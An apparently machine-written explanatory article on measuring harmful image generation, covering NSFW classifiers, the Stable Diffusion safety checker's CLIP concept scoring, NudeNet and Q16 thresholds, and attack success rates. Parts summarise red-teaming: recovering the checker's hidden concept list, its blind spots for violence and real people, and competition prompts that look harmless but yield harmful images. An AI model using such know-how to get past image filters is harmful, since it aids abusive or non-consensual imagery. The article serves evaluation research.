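# Measuring harmful image generation: NSFW classifiers, harmfulness scores and the comparison of bypass results

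## What is measured when a generated image is called harmful

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E made such programs widely available in 2022. Some users wanted pornography, gore or fake pictures of real people. In January 2024, sexually explicit generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the web. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a test of software for recognising such pictures, cites this episode at the start. Companies put filters around their generators to prevent this, and researchers test the filters by trying to get past them.

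Researchers usually report how often prompts got past the filter and how harmful the resulting images were. Both figures measure harm indirectly, because they depend on the chosen definition of harm, whether a person or a program applies it, and, if it is a program, the score at which an image counts as harmful. With other choices, the same images would yield a different percentage.

### From prompt to verdict

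Suppose a user asks for a painting of a medieval battle. A prompt filter first accepts or blocks the text. If the text passes, the generator produces an image, which an image filter accepts or blocks before the user sees it. A study adds a judge, which decides whether the image counts as harmful for the purpose of the study. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts images into classes such as safe and unsafe) or a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in text. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) represent the judge as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each response to a prompt. They distinguish it from the true criterion of success, which it often approximates poorly.

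Commercial systems make the chain slightly more complicated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its April 2026 image model, describes a text check before generation and then a second model that checks the text again, any uploaded images, and the output. Google's filters check for different things at different stages. Google Cloud's published list of block codes for its Gemini image models has a code for "dangerous content" only in the prompt, for a disallowed face only in the finished image, and for hate in both. The generator also does not always receive the prompt that the user typed. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, GPT-4 expands a vague request into a more detailed one before passing it on.

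| Stage | What a study can count there |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompts submitted |
| Prompt filter | Prompts blocked and prompts accepted |
| Generator | Images produced, including those that no user will see |
| Image filter | Images blocked and images let through |
| Delivered image | Prompts that ended in a visible picture |
| Judge | Harmful images, within whichever of these pools the judge examined |

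Only the company can count all of this. An outsider who gets an error message instead of a picture may not know which filter triggered the message, and cannot judge an image that the image filter withheld.

The Images 2.0 card gives numbers for most of the stages. OpenAI ran prompts it had designed to provoke violations and collected 3,112 images. An automated grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, classified 685 of them as policy violations. OpenAI then checked separately which of those 685 each filter would have caught. The prompt filter would have caught 529, the image filter 598, at least one of the two 658, and neither of them 27, so both would have caught 469. In live use the prompt filter runs first, so the image filter would face only the 156 violating cases that the prompt filter had missed. It would stop 129 of those, or 83%, whereas the same filter caught 87% when OpenAI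 tested it alone on all 685.

Three rates built from such counts are common in the literature. The *bypass rate* is the share of submitted prompts that get past the filter or filters, whatever the image shows. The *harmful share among bypassed prompts* is the share of bypassed prompts whose images a judge calls harmful. The *end-to-end harmful rate* is the share of all submitted prompts that both get past the filters and yield an image that a judge calls harmful. Papers often report one of these rates, or a variant, as the "attack success rate", so each reported attack success rate needs a definition next to it.

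### "Not safe for work" and "unsafe"

NSFW, "not safe for work", began as a warning on links that people shouldn't open at the office. In research on image generators, it usually means nudity or sex, which is mainly what two widely used classifiers, NudeNet and LAION's NSFW_Detector, detect. "Unsafe" and "inappropriate" are broader terms that may also include violence, hate, self-harm, deception and much else. If a study reports few "unsafe" images based on a nudity detector, it has shown only that few of the images contain nudity.

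The eleven categories in UnsafeBench show how much the broader terms can cover. Qu and colleagues took them from OpenAI's content policy for DALL-E. They then had a language model propose examples for each category, and searched for candidate images using both these examples and the policy's own terms.

| Category | What it covers | One of the search examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hateful symbols, demeaning stereotypes, likening groups to animals or objects | Confederate flag |
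| Harassment | Mocking, threatening or bullying an individual | Being stalked |
| Violence | Violent acts, and the suffering or humiliation of others | War and combat scenes |
| Self-harm | Suicide, cutting, eating disorders | Nail-biting |
| Sexual | Nudity, sexual acts or services, content intended to arouse | Sensual dancing |
| Shocking | Bodily fluids, obscene gestures, other disgusting subjects | Demonic figure |
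| Illegal activity | Drug use, theft, vandalism | Graffiti |
| Deception | Major conspiracies, and events tied to current geopolitics | The moon landing hoax |
| Political | Politicians, ballot boxes, protests, campaign material | Political cartoons |
| Public and personal health | Treatment, prevention, diagnosis or spread of disease; people who are ill | Vaccination |
| Spam | Unsolicited bulk content | Online casino |

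The list includes pictures of ballot boxes, which few people would call harmful, because it began as OpenAI's rules for a new product. An article published by the Mozilla Foundation quotes the policy's opening line, which told users not to make images "that are not G-rated or that could cause harm" (G is the American film rating for what children may watch). OpenAI has since rewritten the rules, and its *Usage Policies* now prohibit certain uses of its services, such as harassment, defamation or non-consensual intimate content, rather than listing what a picture may not show. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sorts its test results under another set of headings, which still includes "Political", but health and spam no longer have their own headings.

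The totals depend on which categories count as harmful. Human annotators called 4,048 of the UnsafeBench images unsafe. They assigned 683 of these to Sexual, 487 to Political and 160 to Hate, choosing the predominant category when an image fitted several. A perfect nudity detector would therefore find roughly a sixth of the images this dataset counts as unsafe. Someone who considers political content such as campaign posters harmless would exclude about three times as many images as the Hate category contains.

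A classifier can also return a score for a category it did not check. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers sorts text and images into thirteen categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) marks seven of them as text only, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors. If a researcher submits an image without text, the model returns a score of 0 in those seven, so a 0 for hate on a picture of a swastika means that the model did not check the image for hate.

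### Scores, thresholds and CLIP

Most classifiers give an image a score and flag it as unsafe if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide includes an example in which a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The model flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence, so the threshold for violence is evidently below 0.86 and the one for graphic violence above 0.38. A developer who set the graphic violence threshold at 0.3 would get a second flag from the same image. A classifier's flag rate is the share of a set of images that it marks as unsafe at a given threshold.

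OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. The score doesn't measure severity, so a clear image of a scuffle may score higher than an image of a massacre obscured by fog. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration, so a threshold of 0.5 may select different images from one year to the next. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists "Health" as a category that the system can score but Google does not use for filtering.

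Many image classifiers, including four of the five conventional ones in UnsafeBench, are built on CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector in the same space. Each training batch contained 32,768 image-text pairs, and the task was to match each image with its text among about a billion possible pairings. Training moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Afterwards, the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for "a photo of a dog", though nobody labelled the photograph "dog" for training.

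"Near" here means a small angle, and the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an image vector v and a text vector t, it is (v · t) / (|v| |t|), the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A crude harm classifier needs little more than this measure. Its builder lists words for the content to be caught, turns them into vectors, and flags every image whose similarity to one of them exceeds a threshold. CLIP learned in training which words go with which pictures, but builders decide what counts as harm, either through their choice of words and thresholds or through the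 labelled examples they use to train a small classifier on top of CLIP's image vectors.

### The errors of a judge, on 100 images

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust more, usually human ones. For example, people might have labelled 20 of 100 images harmful.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (human label) | 16 | 4 | 20 |
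| Harmless (human label) | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The true-positive rate, also called *recall*, is the share of harmful images that the judge flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. OpenAI uses the term recall for the 658 of 685 violating images that at least one filter would have caught. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that the judge flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are harmful, here 16 of 24, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, and it is low if either of them is low. It does not count the 72 harmless images that the judge correctly left unflagged. The flag rate is 24%, although only 20% of the images are harmful.

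Lowering the threshold catches at least as many harmful images but also raises more false alarms. Precision also depends on how common harmful images are. If the same judge is applied to 1,000 images of which 10 are harmful, it flags 8 of the 10 and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so precision falls from 67% to 7%.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system flagged 0.05% of DALL-E 2's first three million images as possible violations (1,500 images), and that human reviewers confirmed 30% of the flags (450 images), which is a precision of 30%. The 450 excludes any violations the system missed, so it doesn't support the news site's conclusion that 450 of the three million images broke the rules. Computing the recall would require some check of the unflagged images.

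Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is when most images are harmless. The judge in the table agrees with the human label on 88 images of 100, but one that never flagged anything would agree on 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If the judge flagged 24% of images at random and people called 20% harmful at random, they would agree on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 65.6%. Kappa is the observed excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess: (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that never flags anything.

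Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters and is used here mainly to test the human labels. Suppose the labels in the table came from a majority vote of three people. All three called 12 of the images harmful, two called another 8 harmful, one called another 12 harmful, and none called the remaining 68 harmful. Every pair of raters agrees on the 80 unanimous images, and one pair in three agrees on each of the 20 split images, so the average agreement is (80 + 20/3) / 100 = 0.867. Of the 300 votes, 64 (21.3%) were for "harmful", so two votes drawn at random would match with probability 0.213² + 0.787² = 0.664. Kappa is therefore (0.867 − 0.664) / (1 − 0.664) = 0.60.

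Qu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 for the UnsafeBench labels, which they interpret as moderate agreement. The three annotators were co-authors of the paper and had all read the same definitions before labeling. A classifier that disagrees with one of these labels may be wrong, or it may agree with an annotator who was outvoted.

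## The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, and anyone with a suitable graphics card could then run it at home. No company handles the images made this way, so any filter has to be distributed with the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a safety classifier "included by default" and added that users could readily adjust its parameters. This classifier, known as the safety checker, replaces each image it flags with a black one. Its code is open, so outsiders can trace its decisions step by step, which they cannot do with OpenAI's or Google's filters.

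The documentation gave much less detail than the code. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* says that the model identifies NSFW images and derives from CLIP, but has only "More information needed" under training data, testing data and results. natolambert's text for the generator's documentation, in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, explains that the checker compares images with a fixed list of NSFW concepts, each with a hand-engineered weight, and that the developers deliberately hid the list to make reverse engineering harder. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) report that the developers gave them a different reason, which was to spare users the explicit words.

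### How the checker decides

Hugging Face's *safety checker* (2023) follows the crude recipe for building a harm classifier on CLIP. It uses 17 concepts, each a word or short phrase stored as a vector of 768 numbers with its own threshold. An image's score for a concept is its cosine similarity to that vector minus the threshold. The checker flags the image if any score is positive.

The checker also stores three vectors for concepts labeled "special care" in the code. These can't flag an image by themselves. If the image comes close enough to one of them, the checker adds 0.01 to the scores for all 17 other concepts, which has the same effect as lowering their thresholds by 0.01.

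Write v for the image's vector, c₁ to c₁₇ for the vectors of the deciding concepts and t₁ to t₁₇ for their thresholds. The score for concept i is

sᵢ = cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a

where a is 0.01 if the image exceeds the threshold of at least one special care concept, and 0 otherwise. The checker flags the image if sᵢ > 0 for at least one i. (An appendix by Rando and colleagues has the two values of a the wrong way round, though their main text agrees with the code.)

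This example uses a painting of bathers on a beach and only two concepts. The thresholds, 0.19 for "nude" and 0.21 for "18+", are real, but the similarities are invented.

| | "nude" | "18+" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image | 0.184 | 0.170 |
| Threshold | 0.190 | 0.210 |
| Score | −0.006 | −0.040 |
| Score if a special care concept also matches | 0.004 | −0.030 |

Neither ordinary score is positive, so the painting passes. Now suppose the painter adds a child with a bucket, which brings the image over the threshold for a special care concept but leaves its similarities to the ordinary concepts unchanged. The score for "nude" rises to 0.004. One positive score is enough, so the checker blacks out the picture even though the score for "18+" is clearly negative.

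The thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so even a flagged image's vector points in a very different direction from the concept's vector. The adjustment of 0.01 is a quarter of the range of thresholds. According to a comment in the code, raising it makes the filter stricter but also blocks more harmless images.

The checker computes 17 margins but returns only a yes or no for each image. A researcher who uses it as a judge therefore gets a flag rate, and would have to modify the code to get a harmfulness score.

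### What the 17 concepts cover

Rando and colleagues recovered the hidden list by guessing. They ran common English words, lists of profanities, names of body parts and the names of large Reddit forums through the same text encoder, and checked which ones exactly matched a stored vector. This took about a minute on one graphics card. They matched 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. They later confirmed the result with a list they found in a repository of LAION, the group behind the NSFW_Detector.

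All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex. Besides "nude" and "18+", they include "sexual", "naked", "porn", "explicit content" and "uncensored". The special care concepts all describe children, so their only effect is to make the check for sexual content stricter when an image seems to show a child.

The checker has no concept for violence, gore, hate symbols or self-harm. It flags an image of a massacre only if the image resembles one of the sexual concepts, and Rando and colleagues found that violent images passed. The checker also receives only the image, not the prompt, and does not check whether the person shown is real, so a fake photograph of a politician in a compromising but fully clothed situation passes too.

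The checker also blocks harmless images. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near the text "nsfw", presumably because his name often appears alongside such content on the internet. The checker also flagged some abstract images with no people in them.

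These are anecdotes rather than error rates, but other researchers had a similar impression. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) introduced *Safe Latent Diffusion*, a method for making Stable Diffusion produce less inappropriate content. In the paper's supplement, they declined to use the checker to evaluate images because of its "high false positive rate", but still thought it suitable for warning users. This is reasonable, since false alarms that would distort a measurement are tolerable in a warning.

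### Adversarial Nibbler

A public competition provided a much larger comparison with human labels. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) invited anyone to look for prompts that read as harmless but lead an image generator to produce something harmful. The first round ran from July to October 2023. Participants typed a prompt into a website, which returned up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The site shuffled the images and did not show which generator had made each one. Participants could select an image that looked harmful and submit it with the prompt, along with the type of harm, the group of people it targeted and the strategy behind the prompt.

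Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 made submissions, and the dataset contains 1,518 pairs of prompt and image. One person submitted more than a third of them. Quaye and colleagues downsampled this person's submissions for some analyses, but apparently not for their classifier comparison, where the counts add up to about the full dataset.

Fourteen professional raters with training in safety work then checked the submissions, with five raters for each pair of prompt and image. They marked the image and the prompt separately as "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure", and named the types of harm. A tenth of the items each rater saw were tests with known answers, on which the raters averaged 92% accuracy for images and 82% for prompts. For the comparison with classifiers, an image counted as safe if at least three of the five raters called it safe, and as unsafe otherwise, so an image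 with two votes for "safe", two for "unsafe" and one for "unsure" counted as unsafe.

Participants had an incentive to find harm. They earned points on a leaderboard for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe, with a bonus for variety. The raters did not always agree with them:

| Type of harm | Images, according to participants | At least 1 rater | At least 2 raters | At least 3 raters |
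|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups, harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 98 | 38 |

An image can appear in several rows. As the requirement gets stricter, the number of sexual images hardly changes, but very few stereotype images remain. A claim about how well a classifier detects stereotypes could therefore rest on 150 images or on three, depending on the requirement. Quaye and colleagues suspect that what people count as a stereotype depends heavily on their background, and they concede that their raters were probably less diverse than the participants.

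Quaye and colleagues ran five automatic judges over the submissions. Two were sets of unnamed proprietary classifiers. The other three were publicly available: the Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity and similar traits, a small classifier for inappropriate text, and the Stable Diffusion safety checker. The rates below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Judge | What it examined | Share flagged of what people called unsafe | Share flagged of what people called safe |
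|---|---|---|---|
| Five proprietary text classifiers | Prompts | 31% | 16% |
| Perspective API | Prompts | under 1% | 0% |
| Inappropriate text classifier | Prompts | 61% | 48% |
| Seven proprietary image classifiers | Images | 86% | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | Images | 40% | 4% |

People called 70.5% of the images unsafe. The checker flagged 40% of those images (28.2% of the dataset). Of all the images it flagged, people had called 96% unsafe. Its F1 score is 0.56, measured on a different set of images from its UnsafeBench scores.

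This behavior is very different from the over-sensitive filtering that Schramowski and colleagues rejected. The two findings are compatible because a false-positive rate depends on which harmless images the classifier is tested on, and Nibbler has few ordinary ones. Participants had submitted even its "safe" images as harmful.

A prompt that seems safe can still produce a harmful image, so judging prompts is no substitute for judging images. Raters and the proprietary classifiers both labelled 657 of the prompts safe, yet people judged 64% of the resulting images unsafe. That percentage is inflated because participants submitted a prompt only when they thought it had produced a harmful image.

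### Counting only the sexual images

Quaye and colleagues note that the checker focuses mainly on sexually explicit content and will probably miss images that break other rules. Missing violence is arguably not a fault in a nudity filter, so if about 301 of the unsafe images had no sexual content, the checker could not fairly be expected to catch them.

The paper does not break down the checker's results by type of harm, so the totals give only an upper limit on the share of sexual images it caught. The checker correctly flagged 28.2% of 1,518 images, or about 428, and at least three raters called 769 images sexually explicit. If all 428 were among those 769, the checker caught about 56% of the sexual images and missed about 341. The share would be lower if some of the 428 were not sexually explicit.

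The reply is right that the 40% figure mixes two different failings, but this accounts for fewer than half of the misses. Of the about 642 unsafe images the checker missed, at least 341 were sexually explicit, the kind it was built to catch. A mismatch of definitions is unlikely to explain this, because the competition defined sexually explicit imagery as nudity or sexual conduct, which is close to a summary of the checker's word list.

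Nor were the sexual images impossible to classify. The breakdown by harm that Quaye and colleagues do provide is for the seven proprietary image classifiers, and covers images in which at least two raters saw the harm in question:

| Type of harm | Images | Share of unsafe images that the proprietary classifiers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 805 | 99.5% |
| Violent or graphic | 259 | 58.8% |
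| Other | 96 | 32.5% |
| Hate | 12 | 30.0% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 21 | 23.5% |

The last two rows are nearly useless as estimates, since the 30% for hate comes from 3 images out of 10. The violence figure is more reliable, but it may overstate how well the classifiers detect violence. An image counted as flagged if any of the seven classifiers gave it more than a 50% probability of harm, so an image with both blood and nudity could count as detected violence because a nudity classifier flagged it.

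The 40% and 56% figures don't estimate how often the checker fails in everyday use, because participants were looking for failures. Quaye and colleagues also chose generators that had some safety filtering. If any of them used the checker, it had already removed the images it could recognise as unsafe, so it would flag few of those that remained.

### Whether newer generators still include it

The checker came as standard with the first generation of Stable Diffusion. Runway's repository for version 1.5, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, has a folder with the checker's weights. Version 2, released in November 2022, did not include the checker by default. That month patrickvonplaten (2022), in *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, changed the model's files to suppress the warning about the checker. In a thread on Hugging Face's forum, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1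 pipeline?*, users add it back by hand. This works because the checker takes only an image as input, and the image can come from any program, so researchers can also apply the checker to images from DALL-E 2.

More recent open models take other approaches. Black Forest Labs (2026), the developer of FLUX, supplies filters with its open-weight models and releases the most capable ones under licences that require filtering during use. Its *FLUX.2 dev* model card lists filters for prompts and finished images, covering NSFW content and intellectual property infringement. On its *flux.2-klein-4b* page, NVIDIA tells users of a smaller model in the same family to implement content filtering themselves. A study that reports testing an open generator "with the safety filter on" therefore has to name the filter, because the phrase could mean the 2022 checker with its 17 sexual concepts, a newer pair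 of filters, or whatever the researchers installed.

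## NudeNet and Q16: two detectors applied to the same images

Researchers who test open generators usually supply their own classifier, and many use NudeNet, Q16 or both. NudeNet checks images for body parts, and Q16 checks them for anything that people might find morally objectionable. Both are free and can score tens of thousands of images without human raters. But researchers must choose the settings for each, and two papers from 2026 used different ones.

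### What NudeNet returns

*Lightweight Nudity Detection*, NudeNet's project page, shows a sample result for one picture. The program detected an exposed belly (confidence 0.799) and a female face (0.788), and located each with a box defined by four numbers. The output includes no overall classification of the picture. The possible labels include exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks, but also faces, feet, armpits and several covered body parts.

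Researchers therefore have to decide which labels count as unsafe. If every label counted, a passport photo would be unsafe because it shows a face. Faces are easy to exclude, but bellies and men's chests are harder to decide on. The smaller "base" detector in NudeNet version 2 has six labels, all for exposed parts, including the belly and the male breast, so counting all six could flag a man in swimming trunks.

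The study also has to choose a confidence threshold. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, keep detections with a confidence of at least 0.6, the default in their setup. They call an image unsafe if any remaining detection has an unsafe label, but their description of the evaluators does not list the unsafe labels. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use 0.8 because they found that NudeNet gave too many false positives at lower thresholds. Both detections in the sample picture pass the 0.6 threshold but fall short of 0.8, the belly by less than 0.001.

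Ten invented images show how much these choices matter. Each has a single detection, and a person has also decided whether it shows nudity.

| Image | Label | Confidence | Nude, according to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exposed genitals | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | Exposed female breast | 0.91 | Yes |
| 3 | Exposed buttocks | 0.86 | Yes |
| 4 | Exposed belly | 0.79 | No |
| 5 | Exposed female breast | 0.74 | Yes |
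| 6 | Exposed male breast | 0.68 | No |
| 7 | Exposed belly | 0.63 | No |
| 8 | Exposed buttocks | 0.55 | Yes |
| 9 | Exposed female breast | 0.31 | No |
| 10 | Exposed belly | 0.12 | No |

If all these labels count, the flag rate is 70% at a threshold of 0.6 and 30% at 0.8. The person found nudity in 50% of the images. The lower threshold catches four of the five nude images but also flags three harmless ones. The higher threshold removes the false alarms but catches only three nude images. If the study keeps the threshold at 0.6 but ignores bellies and male breasts, the flag rate is 40%, with four of the five nude images caught and no false alarms. In this example, leaving out those labels works better than raising the threshold.

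The 0.6 and the 0.8 may apply to different quantities. Version 2 of NudeNet came as a detector, which finds body parts, and as a classifier, which scores the whole image. Xue and colleagues name the detector, while Kil and colleagues describe NudeNet as a classifier. The current NudeNet package makes it harder to tell which model was used, since it includes one by default and lets users download a larger one. A paper that reports "NudeNet at 0.8" without the version, model and labels omits much of what a reader needs to repeat the measurement.

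A study can count images or body parts. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts body parts in one of its analyses. Concept erasure means training or steering a generator so that it no longer depicts something, such as nudity. The paper measures success by the erasure proportion, which is the drop in the number of detections divided by the original number.

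Suppose a generator produces 10 nude images with 25 exposed body parts in total, and 8 nude images with 10 exposed parts after erasure. The erasure proportion is 20% if the study counts images and 60% if it counts parts. Chen and colleagues also subtract the erasure proportion for other body parts from that for genitals, to see whether a method removes genital nudity specifically or reduces all exposure alike. If genital detections here fell from 10 to 2 and the others from 15 to 8, the difference would be 80% − 47%, or 33 percentage points.

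### What Q16 compares

Q16 was designed to help people screen image datasets, not to judge generated images. It is named after Question 16 in a questionnaire for people who publish datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Checking millions of photographs by hand is impractical, so Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built a tool that picks out candidates for a person to review.

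Like the Stable Diffusion safety checker, Q16 compares an image's CLIP vector with stored vectors, but it learns these from photographs instead of taking them from a list of words. Schramowski and colleagues began with two sentences, one saying that the image is about something positive and the other that it is about something negative. These sentences were not very good at picking out objectionable images, so the researchers left CLIP unchanged and adjusted the two sentences' vectors directly until they separated the training photographs as well as possible. The adjusted vectors may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

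Q16's training photographs came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, in which 2,716 people rated 2,941 photographs on how morally good or bad their content was. Schramowski and colleagues treated the 962 photographs with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate and the 712 with an average above 3.5 as counterexamples. The best version of Q16 in the paper classified 96.3% of held-out photographs correctly. But this test excluded the 1,267 photographs in between, 43% of the database, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

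To turn similarities into a decision, let s₁ be the image's cosine similarity to the "inappropriate" vector and s₀ its similarity to the other one. The version that Xue and colleagues use multiplies both by 100 and converts them into a probability:

p = e^(100 s₁) / (e^(100 s₀) + e^(100 s₁))

They flag the image if the "inappropriate" vector is the closer match, which with two vectors is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Kil and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7. For an image with s₁ = 0.215 and s₀ = 0.210, p is 0.62, so the first rule flags it and the second does not. If both papers scale the similarities in the same way, the stricter rule requires s₁ to exceed s₀ by about 0.0085. That margin is small, but even slight changes in the similarities have a large effect on Q16's probabilities.

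Q16 covers far more than nudity. Schramowski and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.33 million photographs, and it flagged 40,501 of them, or 3%. The flagged images included swastikas, Ku Klux Klan uniforms, scenes of torture and exposed genitals. The objects it flagged most often were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and it also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. The researchers designed Q16 to flag broadly because they expected a person to review the results, a step that is missing when a study uses it as an automatic judge. They advised against simply removing the flagged images, and warned that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the people who rated the training photographs.

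### I2P and the rule "unsafe if either flags it"

Much of this automatic scoring goes back to I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which *Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced as a test for image generators. It contains 4,703 prompts written by real users, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Each prompt comes with scores from three detectors, given as the percentage of its Stable Diffusion images that were classed as inappropriate. The definition of "inappropriate" comes from Question 16, and two of the researchers behind I2P had also built Q16. The test set and the detector are therefore based on the same idea of harm, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they had been developed independently.

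*Safe Latent Diffusion* also includes an early use of NudeNet. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for the "body" of people from each of 50 countries, made 100 images per country, and used NudeNet to look for exposed genitals. NudeNet flagged 35% of the images on average, but over 75% of those for Japan. The choice of label was clear, and a comparison between countries is less sensitive to NudeNet's errors than an absolute rate, if it makes similar errors for each country.

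Most I2P prompts are not obviously offensive. Chen and colleagues scored them with the Perspective API and found only 1.5% in the highest toxicity range. Yet when they made one image per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, human experts found nudity, violence or horror in 41% of the images. They also found so many inconsistencies in I2P's own category labels that they labelled everything again. A result for "the violence prompts" in I2P may therefore include images with no violence.

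Since I2P covers seven kinds of harm, NudeNet alone would miss most of them. Q16 is broader, but it was not trained specifically to detect nudity, so Kil and colleagues do not use it for their nudity tests. Xue and colleagues therefore run both detectors on every image and call an image unsafe if either flags it.

Counting an image as harmful when either detector flags it misses fewer harmful images than using one detector alone, but it also produces more false alarms. If each detector flags 10% of harmless images, the combination flags between 10% and 20% of them, depending on how often both detectors wrongly flag the same image. The combined figure also doesn't show why an image was flagged. For example, a sexual prompt may produce an image of a clothed person holding a revolver. If Q16 flags the revolver, the result could be mistaken for a failure to suppress sexual content.

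Both detectors miss some kinds of harm. Xue and colleagues also tried prompts about subjects such as financial advice and legal opinions, and recorded very low rates of unsafe images. They caution that this may reflect gaps in what the detectors can recognise rather than a safe generator. NudeNet was trained on body parts and Q16 on moral ratings of photographs, so neither seems suited to detecting harmful financial advice in an image.

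The next choice is how to add up the flags. Xue and colleagues made ten images for each I2P prompt, 47,030 in all, and report two percentages. One is the share of all images that either detector flagged. The other is the share of prompts for which at least one of the ten images was flagged. They call both an "attack success rate", although these rates describe flagged images and do not measure whether a prompt got past a filter. Their results for the generator FLUX.1 Dev, with and without various methods meant to make it safer, include the following:

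| Version of FLUX.1 Dev | Images flagged | Prompts with at least one flagged image |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| SAFREE | 30.1% | 61.3% |
| SAeUron | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| EraseDiff | 23.7% | 53.8% |
| Erasing | 23.1% | 58.5% |
| SafeDIG (the paper's own method) | 11.5% | 38.0% |

SAeUron and Erasing both reduce the share of flagged images but increase the share of prompts that produce at least one flagged image. This can happen if the methods leave fewer flagged images but spread them over more prompts. A reader who saw only one of the two columns would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether the methods help or do harm from a reader who saw only the other.

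The second percentage also depends on how many images a study makes per prompt. A study that made 100 images per prompt with the same generator, instead of ten, would find at least as many prompts with a flagged image. If every image from the unmodified generator had the same 24.7% chance of being flagged, about 94% of prompts would produce at least one flagged image in ten tries. The actual figure is 54%, so the flags are concentrated on certain prompts.

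Xue and colleagues also estimate a worst case. They draw 25 prompts at random, record the highest percentage of flagged images for any one of them, and average this over 10,000 draws. This average can be close to 100% even if most prompts produce no flagged images. If one prompt in ten always produced flagged images, 93% of the draws would include such a prompt and score 100%.

### The same images under a different judge

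Differences between studies are hard to interpret when the generator, prompts and detectors all differ. Kil and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the same images twice. They compared EBSG, their concept erasure method, with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their main judge was a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which sorted the images into four classes. In the nudity test, "Full" means explicit nudity, "Partial" means some exposure, "Safe" means a fully covered person, and "NotRelevant" means no person in the picture. The safety rate is the share of images classed as Safe or Partial. The researchers then ran NudeNet on the nudity images and Q16 on most of the others.

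They used four sets of 79 to 1,000 prompts designed to produce nudity. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged at a threshold of 0.8, where lower is better. The second is the safety rate according to the vision-language model, where higher is better.

| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4DN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 64.8 / 64.1 | 63.3 / 45.6 | 87.1 / 35.9 | 88.7 / 25.2 |
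| SDD | 29.6 / 90.8 | 25.3 / 88.6 | 56.1 / 81.3 | 63.6 / 72.2 |
| RECE | 9.2 / 90.1 | 8.9 / 54.4 | 46.7 / 79.4 | 13.9 / 70.2 |
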